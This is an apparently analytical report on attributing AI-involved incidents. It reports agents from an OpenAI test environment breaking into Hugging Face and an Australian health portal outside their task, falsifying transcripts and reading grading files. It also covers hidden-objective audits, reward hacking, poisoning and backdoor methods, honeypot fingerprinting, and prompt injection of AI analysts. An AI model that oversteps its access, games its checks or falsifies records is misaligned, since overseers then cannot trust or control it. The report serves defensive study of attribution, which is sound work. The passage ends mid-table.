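Hugging Face had the best chance of finding the culprit without help, because its evidence already included OpenAI's hostname and the police could have asked OpenAI about it. The other leads would have taken them to innocent people. The storage account belonged to somebody whose credential had been exposed online, and the agents had launched part of the attack from a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. If OpenAI had replied that hackers must have taken over its server, Hugging Face's original theory of a criminal with an AI tool would have fitted the evidence quite well.

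The breach in Australia would probably have stayed secret if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Services Australia was not investigating, and OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted it to review old runs. OpenAI had connected itself to that intrusion only after agents attacked OpenAI's own computers and set off an alert on 19 July. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have done the review, and the Australian government might never have learned that anyone had been inside the portal.

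Even if an administrator had later found signs of the visit, they would have been hard to interpret. Someone had tried two health agencies in one night, read program files and written a small test file, without taking any patients' records. That could easily be mistaken for a foreign intelligence service testing a way in that it planned to use again.

OpenAI stayed silent in public about DseWiki, but the silence did not last because the agents had left thousands of messages on a public website and too many employees knew. A government cannot count on having public evidence or employees who know about an incident. An agent that talks to other agents on a private server leaves nothing for outside researchers to find, and employees may not know about an incident if nobody has searched for it.

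If OpenAI had kept its network records but not the agents' transcripts, it could still have traced the attack to its test environment by matching the credentials, the hostname and the storage account. But it would have found it much harder to show that the agents had acted without orders. The network records could have looked much the same if an employee had told the agents to attack, or if an outsider had broken into the test environment and taken them over.

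When the intruder is an open-weight model, investigators may have no company to ask. If someone had run such a model on rented computers and lost control of it, the model's developer would have had no record of the run, and the person responsible could have deleted the only record. Hugging Face could have investigated just as thoroughly and learned no more than it knew on 16 July, when it had documented the AI intruder well but had only assumed who sent it.

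## Evidence that could separate self-directed AI from AI under human orders

Victims can often tell from their own machines that an AI was operating, but they need evidence of purpose to tell whether anyone ordered the attack. Hugging Face's mistake about a human sponsor showed that these are separate questions.

### Signs that an AI was operating

Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, disclosed that November, by a hacking group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. At the campaign's peak, the group's copies of Claude made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several a second. They also attacked several organisations in parallel. No person can type that fast, but an ordinary script can, so speed is better evidence of an AI when the intruder also adapts to whatever it finds.

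A slow intruder may still be an AI. In *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), three experts assessed ways of telling AI that acts on its own from AI that people direct, and all three doubted that timing would be reliable. An agent can add random delays or keep to office hours, and one that works through a long task step by step may look slow without adding any delays.

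Language models also make unusual mistakes. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A victim might see attempts to log in with passwords that never existed, or commands for software that nobody had installed. Criminals who guess passwords also produce failed logins, so a plausible invention, such as a username that follows an agency's naming rules but belongs to nobody, would be stronger evidence of a language model.

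Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who touches it is suspect. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server with instructions hidden in the text it showed to visitors. Ordinary hacking software ignores such text and a person would probably find it odd, but a language model may run the requested command. Reworr and Volkov also measured how quickly visitors replied. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents.

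By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, only three of which had met both tests (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). However, the decoys could detect only fully autonomous agents, and they mostly attracted hackers scanning the internet for easy targets. An agent looking for Australian medical statistics would have had no reason to visit one.

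Hidden instructions also work less well on newer models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found them unreliable against models such as Claude Opus 5, and the instructions can alert the agent to the trap. They propose instead a decoy that requires information before it grants access. One decoy offers what look like the keys to an electricity company's substations, but an agent must first state which model it is running and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. If the agent lies about the model, its writing style may still reveal which one it is running.

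These decoys can also identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. If the agent tries to log in with the shortened password, the decoy's owner can work out which harness shortened it.

In tests with 15 models, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs by combining what the agent said it was with its writing style. They picked the right harness from four options in 92 per cent of runs. Most of the success in identifying models came from agents that told the truth about which model they were. Writing style alone identified the model in 36 to 54 per cent of runs, depending on the test, compared with about 7 per cent for a random guess.

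The researchers then told six of the models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92 per cent of runs. The accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while the accuracy of identifying models by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. Investigators should therefore give more weight to how an agent writes than to what it calls itself. Agents may also give false names without being told to lie. One agent running Grok 4.6 described its model in 69 different ways over 123 connection attempts.

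The tests included few of the most capable commercial models, because most of those refused to carry out the attacks. A correct match would also identify only the model. If Hugging Face had learned which model was attacking it, it would have known which developer to ask, but not whether the attack came from a spy, a thief or a runaway test, since all three can involve the same model.

Similar methods can detect agents on ordinary websites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with people booking flights, shopping and using a forum. A classifier trained on features such as typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven agents, while a bot detection product from the internet company Cloudflare detected one. Such a classifier could help detect an agent clicking through a government website. It would be less useful against an agent that sends commands straight to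 the server, because there would be no mouse movements to analyze.

Few security teams are looking for these signs. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the breach. The signs will also become weaker evidence as organisations adopt their own AI agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to blend in with authorised ones, since both may use the same tools. They suggest placing decoys where no authorised agent has any reason to go. An alert from a decoy could still come from a ministry's own agent that had strayed, so the ministry should check for that before looking for a foreign source.

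### Signs that somebody gave the order

Mittelsteadt and colleagues call it an "unsolved challenge" to distinguish agents under human control from those outside it. The experts in Bollinger and colleagues' paper suggested two main signs. One was over-thoroughness, or doing far more than the intruder's goal requires. For example, an AI might disguise a whole program where a person might disguise only one function. The other was a mismatch between ability and goal, such as a state-level attack on a trivial target.

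Excessive thoroughness is probably better evidence that an AI was involved than that it acted without human direction. The experts reasoned that people do the minimum because they have limited time and energy, but an AI doesn't get tired even when it works for a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes AI tools that were thorough because a Russian espionage group wanted the data they collected. The tools helped to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

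The mismatch idea has held up better. It fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a month after *Signals in the Noise* came out, in which hundreds of agents broke in largely to learn how a test was scored. It fits the Medicare breach less well, since many people want medical statistics. It also requires investigators to know the goal, and one of the experts objected that investigators can observe only behaviour, not goals.

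A consistent choice of targets is better evidence of a sponsor. The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, and most of its targets had some connection with Ukraine or military drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. An agent with a narrow task might break into one drone company by accident, but it is much less likely to collect material on the same subject from ministries, manufacturers and former officials.

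Criminals are easier to recognise when they ask for money. In the same report, Anthropic describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters crime group who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. A runaway agent could conceivably write a ransom note, since its training data includes many of them, but somebody would have to control the account that received the payment. The absence of a demand is much less informative, because spies do not usually make one.

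The most direct evidence is the instructions the agent received. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use one specific software flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. These records are strong evidence that OpenAI had not ordered the attack. But the agents also gave one another assignments, so investigators who find an order to attack should trace it to whoever first wrote it.

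An agent's own record of its work can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that runs an agent in an isolated environment and separately records the programs it starts and its network traffic. Among runs that had passed all their tests, the recordings showed unrelated activity in 18 per cent and the agent reading the grading files in 7 per cent. A government that uses agents could keep such recordings alongside the agents' transcripts. The recordings would show what an agent did, but investigators would still need its instructions to learn why.

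### GTG-1002

The GTG-1002 campaign is a well-documented case of AI acting under human orders, because Anthropic could see both the hackers' instructions and the work the AI did. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity set off its defences, then spent ten days mapping it and closing the accounts. The hackers got into a handful of their roughly 30 targets.

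People chose the targets. They persuaded Claude to help by claiming that they were testing clients' defences for legitimate security companies, and they divided the attack into small tasks. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that a single request would have looked like routine security work, and that only the sequence revealed an intrusion. An innocent-sounding prompt is therefore poor evidence that nobody ordered an attack.

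People also made the important decisions. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person then took five to twenty minutes to approve what to keep. A victim might see these reviews as pauses at critical moments, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest can indicate a human operator. But the agents in the July intrusion sometimes waited for approval from other agents.

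Anthropic has strong evidence that people directed the campaign, but its public evidence that they worked for China is weaker. In its report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

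The working hours suggest salaried staff, as in Moonlight Maze, and the holiday suggests a particular country. Both are easy to fake, so the overlap with earlier operations is probably the best of the public reasons, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which servers or habits overlapped.

Critics of Anthropic's report complained mainly that it published too little evidence. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that the report lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein, of Anthropic, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology companies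 and research labs. That would help those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public judge the accusation against China. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency, wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use a Chinese one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. That is possible, but the same kind of explanation could be used to defend almost any attribution against evidence that does not fit. The hackers may simply have thought Claude was the best tool.

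### Comparing the indicators

The table below compares what investigators might see under each of the four explanations. The columns for states and criminals also cover those that use AI.

| Indicator | Foreign state | Criminals | Self-directed AI | Ordinary fault | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many actions a second, day and night | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible, from a faulty script | No |
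| Great technical skill | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Not between attackers |
| Obeys text planted for language models | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Shows an AI, but not who sent it |
| Plausible but invented usernames or passwords | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Suggests an AI, but not who sent it |
| Does far more than the goal requires | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Not between attackers |
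| No demand, and little of value missing | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely | No |
| Great skill used for a trivial goal | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Somewhat, if the goal is known |
| Office hours and national holidays | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Somewhat, but easy to fake |
| Many targets with one strategic theme | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, favours a state |
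| Ransom demand or sale of data | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, favours criminals |
| Instructions that name the victim and ask for access | Likely, if it used AI | Likely, if they used AI | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, favours human orders |
| Developer's records show a task that did not call for a break-in | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Yes, if the records are complete |
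| Same failure on an isolated copy of the system | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Yes, favours a fault |

Much of what a victim notices first fits more than one kind of culprit. Suppose an intruder gets past a ministry's defences, tries hundreds of accounts a minute, reads a few settings files and leaves. A state, a criminal gang or a stray AI agent could have done this. If the logs also show that the intruder opened the mailboxes of three officials working on the same trade negotiation, the case for a state becomes much stronger, whether or not the intruder was an AI.

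Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include a state espionage operator, several criminals and a political activist with stolen account keys, each of whom ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

### When the records are missing or wrong

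The strongest evidence in the table comes from developers, but they have no logs from open-weight models that other people run. These models are good enough for serious attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 one of them, GLM-5.1, scored higher than commercial models such as Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws.

The attackers may still keep records. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model, DeepSeek, and the harness from session logs the attacker had accidentally exposed. If an agent runs on rented computers, the cloud company should at least know who paid for them. Bollinger and colleagues recommend monitoring traffic to the small number of cloud companies that run the most capable models, but this would miss an agent running on its owner's hardware.

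Even a commercial developer's logs may identify the wrong customer. The ShinyHunters suspects stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers can also split the work across several developers' models, so that each developer sees only part of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on the Mexican government that combined Anthropic's coding agent with an OpenAI model.

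Evidence can also be planted. Attackers have fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other organisations then blocked those companies. A state could similarly have its AI agents name a rival's model. It could also give an agent an innocent-looking research task that is almost impossible to finish without breaking into a particular database. The logs would then contain no order to attack, so investigators should also find out who received the results.

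Agents can falsify records too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, in places.

Investigators increasingly need AI to read the records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent of them unread. In a controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and were more accurate. At Hugging Face, AI helped to detect the intrusion and then to separate the real damage from decoy activity in the intruder's log.

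But the AI analyst can be wrong, and an intruder can try to mislead it with a prompt injection. The inquiry into the July intrusion relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI analyst review the case, and its review said the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

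AI analysts also overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers did not catch any of them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A government could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer and checking a random sample by hand. Before the government concludes that nobody ordered an attack, a person should read the agent's original instructions and the passages of reasoning that support this conclusion.

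## Telling poisoned data from ordinary error in intelligence analysis tools

AI can cause an incident without breaking into anything. Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI tool to summarise field reports, and the summaries begin to leave out one country's troop movements. Investigators could search the agency's network for an intruder and find nobody, because the problem is in the tool's training or its input.

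Ordinary error is the most likely cause. Models go out of date, so a tool trained last year may not recognise a regiment that has since been renamed. Training data may also have gaps, perhaps because few reports came from one border region. Language models also produce made-up facts. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of those claims lacked a citation, but a small fraction were fabricated.

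An adversary may instead have poisoned the data, or the model may be misleading people for reasons of its own, which need not be hostile. If the developer rewarded the tool for summaries that analysts approved, it may have left out the troops because it learned that analysts send back alarming summaries. That would be reward hacking, whereas a hostile AI would leave out the troops to keep officials from acting.

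### How poisoning works

Data poisoning is possible because nobody reads everything a model learns from. Developers train language models on billions of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. An attacker might publish a false claim many times in the hope that the model will repeat it. In a more precise attack, called a backdoor, the attacker plants examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour they want. The finished model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so it passes ordinary tests.

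Attackers can also plant false documents in the sources a finished tool consults, without tampering with its training. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given documents to consult before it answers. An agency can delete a bad document from its tool's library much more easily than it can remove something the model has already learned.

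Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They generally trained the larger models on more text, as commercial developers do.

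The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal writing, followed by the trigger and a long run of random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, the share used in earlier work, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

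Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller set of examples), made a model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adding a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to that attack.

The study did not show that 250 documents could make an intelligence tool hide troop movements. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and subtler ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch languages. The largest model tested was about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

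Another reason not to apply the figure to propaganda is that a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what a model learns about it from the poisoned documents. But thousands of accurate accounts would contradict a false story about a famous battle.

### The dispute over Pravda

The best-known suspected case of poisoning involves Pravda, a network of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

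Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was infiltrating chatbots on purpose. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Walter and Muros (2025) report in *Fact check* that some of the sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month, which is very few for so much publishing if the sites were meant for people. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had already warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

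Seven months later, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. They blamed data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find little except propaganda.

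Much of the difference came from the questions. NewsGuard tested the chatbots on each of its 15 false claims with a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was, and an imaginary propagandist's request to write it up. NewsGuard told Walter and Muros that the neutral and leading questions had produced wrong answers about 16 per cent of the time. The propagandist's requests must therefore have succeeded about two-thirds of the time to bring the average up to 33 per cent. Writing propaganda on request shows that a chatbot has poor safeguards, but it is weak evidence that Pravda has influenced the chatbot.

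Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots only neutral questions, and how often the answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the subject. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), gives the count for each question. Three questions were about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five came from NewsGuard's audit and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, so how each chatbot searches the web probably mattered as well.

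Later tests fit this explanation. UTS (2025) published a small retest that found no Pravda sources in answers to broad questions. When NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 using only neutral and leading questions, the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. Google, whose products were in the test, objected that even these questions were rare in normal use.

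By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about data voids. Claude and Mistral, two very different models, repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in nearly half of those answers, and Claude in over a quarter.

NewsGuard's figures also rose over time. Roughly half of the increase came from chatbots answering more often, though the whole rise could look like the result of a successful poisoning campaign. In August 2025 chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the failure rate rose from 26 to 35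 per cent.

Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that Pravda has little effect on ordinary users. Their argument that nobody is targeting data voids is weaker. They point out that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, while a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects. But a network that can publish millions of articles cheaply can cover obscure subjects without concentrating on them. An invented event is also a data void at first. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Russia had not, so mainstream news outlets had not reported its capture.

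Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures come from data voids and others from deliberate corruption. A single failure can have both causes if a propagandist fills a gap that reliable sources left open. The error rate alone cannot show whether anyone meant to mislead the chatbot. The propaganda network's tiny readership is more useful evidence of intent than either side's percentages.

Intelligence agencies have more reason to worry than the Harvard figures suggest, because analysts routinely ask about obscure subjects. For example, they may ask whether soldiers have entered a village that has no independent reporters. GDI's 70 per cent could therefore be a better guide to an agency's risk than the 5 per cent from Alyukov and colleagues, at least if the agency's tool searches the open web.

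### Following an error back to its source

An agency can first check whether the error came from the model or from something the tool looked up by disconnecting the tool from its sources and asking again. If the false claim disappears, analysts should look for the document that supplied it. The tool's citations may not identify that document, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources.

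If the claim remains, the model probably learned it in training, and investigators need to do a provenance check to find out where the training data came from. Some developers do part of this work in advance. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed websites on disinformation blacklists and sites under European Union sanctions, including Pravda, from its training data.

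Blocking websites does not remove their claims from other sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, so a model could learn the claims from Wikipedia. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's warning that new sites keep appearing and that the falsehoods come from other outlets anyway. In GDI's test, blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers that drew on them from 30 in 34 to one. Blocking did not clearly reduce how often Claude agreed with the false claim, though the sample was small.

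Provenance checks can also raise false alarms. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thought these pages would almost certainly skew future models. But developers filter the archive before they use it, and 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds about two billion pages a month.

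DFRLab showed that the number of propaganda pages in the web archive Common Crawl can be a poor guide to what a model will reproduce. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of a propaganda article by the Russian broadcaster RT about Ukrainian "biolabs", and the model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of their content. A check that only counted suspicious pages would have wrongly ranked Reliable Russian News above the RT article.

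A model that recites an article was almost certainly trained on it, but failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn a claim without memorising the wording. Investigators who have the training data can estimate how much each document contributed to a bad answer. If the model is small, they can retrain it without the suspect documents. If the error disappears, those documents probably caused it. Investigators would still need to find out who put them there, since a careless contractor can also mislabel data.

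### Searching for a trigger

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and have no access to the training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set up its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick and works best on small models when investigators have other models for comparison, but in a large model the signs of a backdoor are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that produces it. It takes much more computing power and was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

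Some of the results were very good. In one round, researchers looked for backdoors in programs that detect malicious PDF files. They measured which parts of an input most affected a program's answer, and their best score was 0.99. The score is the chance that their method will rate a randomly chosen backdoored program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

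Another experiment tested language models with a simple probe, which compared a model's internal activity on texts with and without the trigger. The average score was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The researchers had to know the trigger to build the probe, so an agency could use this method to search old files for a trigger it already suspected, but not to find an unknown one.

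When backdoors are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models have backdoors, as in one TrojAI training set of 288 models, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one model in a hundred has a backdoor, about one alarm in twelve is correct.

Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise a cow. An adversary can exploit a shortcut like this without touching the training data.

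People may also fail to recognise a trigger when a search finds one. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team's software tried to reconstruct triggers hidden in an image classifier, and volunteers picked what each reconstruction showed from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but an apple only 3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The methods are least reliable for large language models, where a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues say this makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Removing a backdoor completely is an unsolved problem, so an agency that finds one would be safer replacing the model.

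### Asking another model

Comparing the tool with another developer's model takes fewer resources. If the other model includes the missing troops when given the same reports, the fault is probably in the tool's model. If both models leave the troops out, the comparison is harder to interpret.

Alyukov and colleagues found that several chatbots supported the same false claims when asked the same questions, and argued that different models would be unlikely to produce the same falsehood by chance. This is a good reason to suspect a common source, which could be either deliberately poisoned data or a gap that affects all the models. Claude and Mistral had almost the same failure rate in GDI's test, although different companies built them. Checking one model's answer against another's is of little use if both draw on the same websites.

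An older model can be a better comparison. Llama 3.1 405B's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so those articles cannot have influenced it. If a newer model repeats a claim about events before that date and the older one does not, the later training data are worth checking. The older model cannot help with events after 2023.

Asking a model the same question in another language can also reveal a slant in its training data. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the state's control of Chinese-language media. A government can therefore influence a model without targeting it, by controlling what people publish.

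### Auditing for a hidden objective

To test for the third possible cause, a model with its own reasons to mislead, investigators have to look for a purpose behind the errors. They can vary the circumstances and see whether the errors change. A tool is suspicious if it is accurate in tests but leaves out troops whenever its input indicates that a minister will read the summary. Investigators can also read the tool's written reasoning, search its training for anything that rewarded the omission, and examine its internal activity.

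Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it expected a flawed scoring system to reward, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. An agency that rents a tool over the internet would have only the fourth team's level of access unless the developer agreed to help.

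Four teams are too few to establish an error rate. Because the model had a hidden objective, the exercise also couldn't measure how often auditors would report one that did not exist. Such false alarms are a risk because a backdoor can look like a hidden objective. If an attacker had chosen the word "minister" as the trigger, the tool would also mislead only ministers, even though it had no aim of its own.

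### A tool that miscounts ships

Suppose a defence ministry uses AI to monitor the navy of Elbonia, Lin's fictional country. One model finds the ships in satellite images, and a language model writes the weekly report. One week the report lists 31 warships at Elbonia's main base, but an analyst counts 40 in the images. For other countries' navies, the tool is rarely wrong by more than one ship.

The ministry should first find out which model left out the nine ships. If the image model marked all 40 and the report listed only 31, the language model is at fault, and investigators should examine its sources, its instructions and its possible motives. Suppose instead that the image model missed the nine ships, and that all of them have a yellow deck stripe of the kind Elbonia began painting on its ships in April.

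Drift would explain the missing ships well, because the model learned from pictures of navy ships without stripes, but so would a backdoor triggered by the stripe. Investigators can add the stripe to pictures of other navies' ships. If those ships also disappear from the count, the stripe is the cause, but the model could still have learned this shortcut without any tampering, perhaps because it has seen yellow stripes mainly on ferries.

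The training data could show whether the model was poisoned. Suppose they contain 300 pictures of striped warships labelled as ferries, all from three accounts that joined a public image library in January. No real ship had the stripe until April, so somebody must have made the pictures in advance. If retraining the model without those pictures brings the count back to 40, the case for poisoning is very strong. If all the pictures labelled as ferries show real ferries, ordinary error is much more likely.

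The table shows what investigators would expect to see in each case.

| Test | Ordinary error | Poisoning | A model with its own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the ships by hand | Tool misses unfamiliar or unclear ships, whoever owns them | Tool misses ships that share a feature, mostly Elbonian | Tool may find every ship but report fewer |
| Add the stripe to other navies' ships | Usually little effect, unless the model learned a bad shortcut | Those ships disappear too | No consistent effect |
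| Check where the training images came from | Old images, gaps or scattered mistakes | Similar false labels from a few linked sources | Images look normal, but the scoring may reward low counts |
| Retrain without the suspect images | Error usually remains | Error shrinks or disappears | Error usually remains |
| Ask an independently trained model | May make the same mistake if it has the same gap | Usually correct, unless it learned from the same images | Usually correct |
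| Change who will supposedly read the report | No consistent effect | No effect, unless the wording contains the trigger | Count may change |
| Audit for a hidden objective | No purpose found | No purpose found, though a trigger may look like one | Reasoning or training may reveal why it prefers low counts |

Analysts can count Elbonia's ships by hand while the tests run. If the tests point to poisoning, Elbonia is the obvious suspect because it chose the stripe and benefits from looking weaker. But Elbonia might have announced the new paint scheme in December, which would have given a rival time to make the pictures. That rival might want the ministry to underestimate Elbonia's navy and start a war it would lose. Investigators would have to trace the three accounts to learn who was behind them.

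## How much proof governments need before naming a culprit

The proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. A defence ministry that suspects poisoned data needs little more than a hunch to go back to counting another country's ships by hand. It would need much better evidence to accuse that country in public, freeze a company's money, put someone on trial or retaliate. Most of the rules for these steps assume that a person or a state decided to do the harm, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent acted without orders.

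Some legal duties apply even when no culprit has been identified. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that under British and EU data-protection law, an organisation generally has to tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it. The deadline is the same whether the intruder was a spy, a thief or an AI agent.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. When analysts describe how likely something is, they must choose their words from one of two fixed lists.

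| First list | Second list | Probability |
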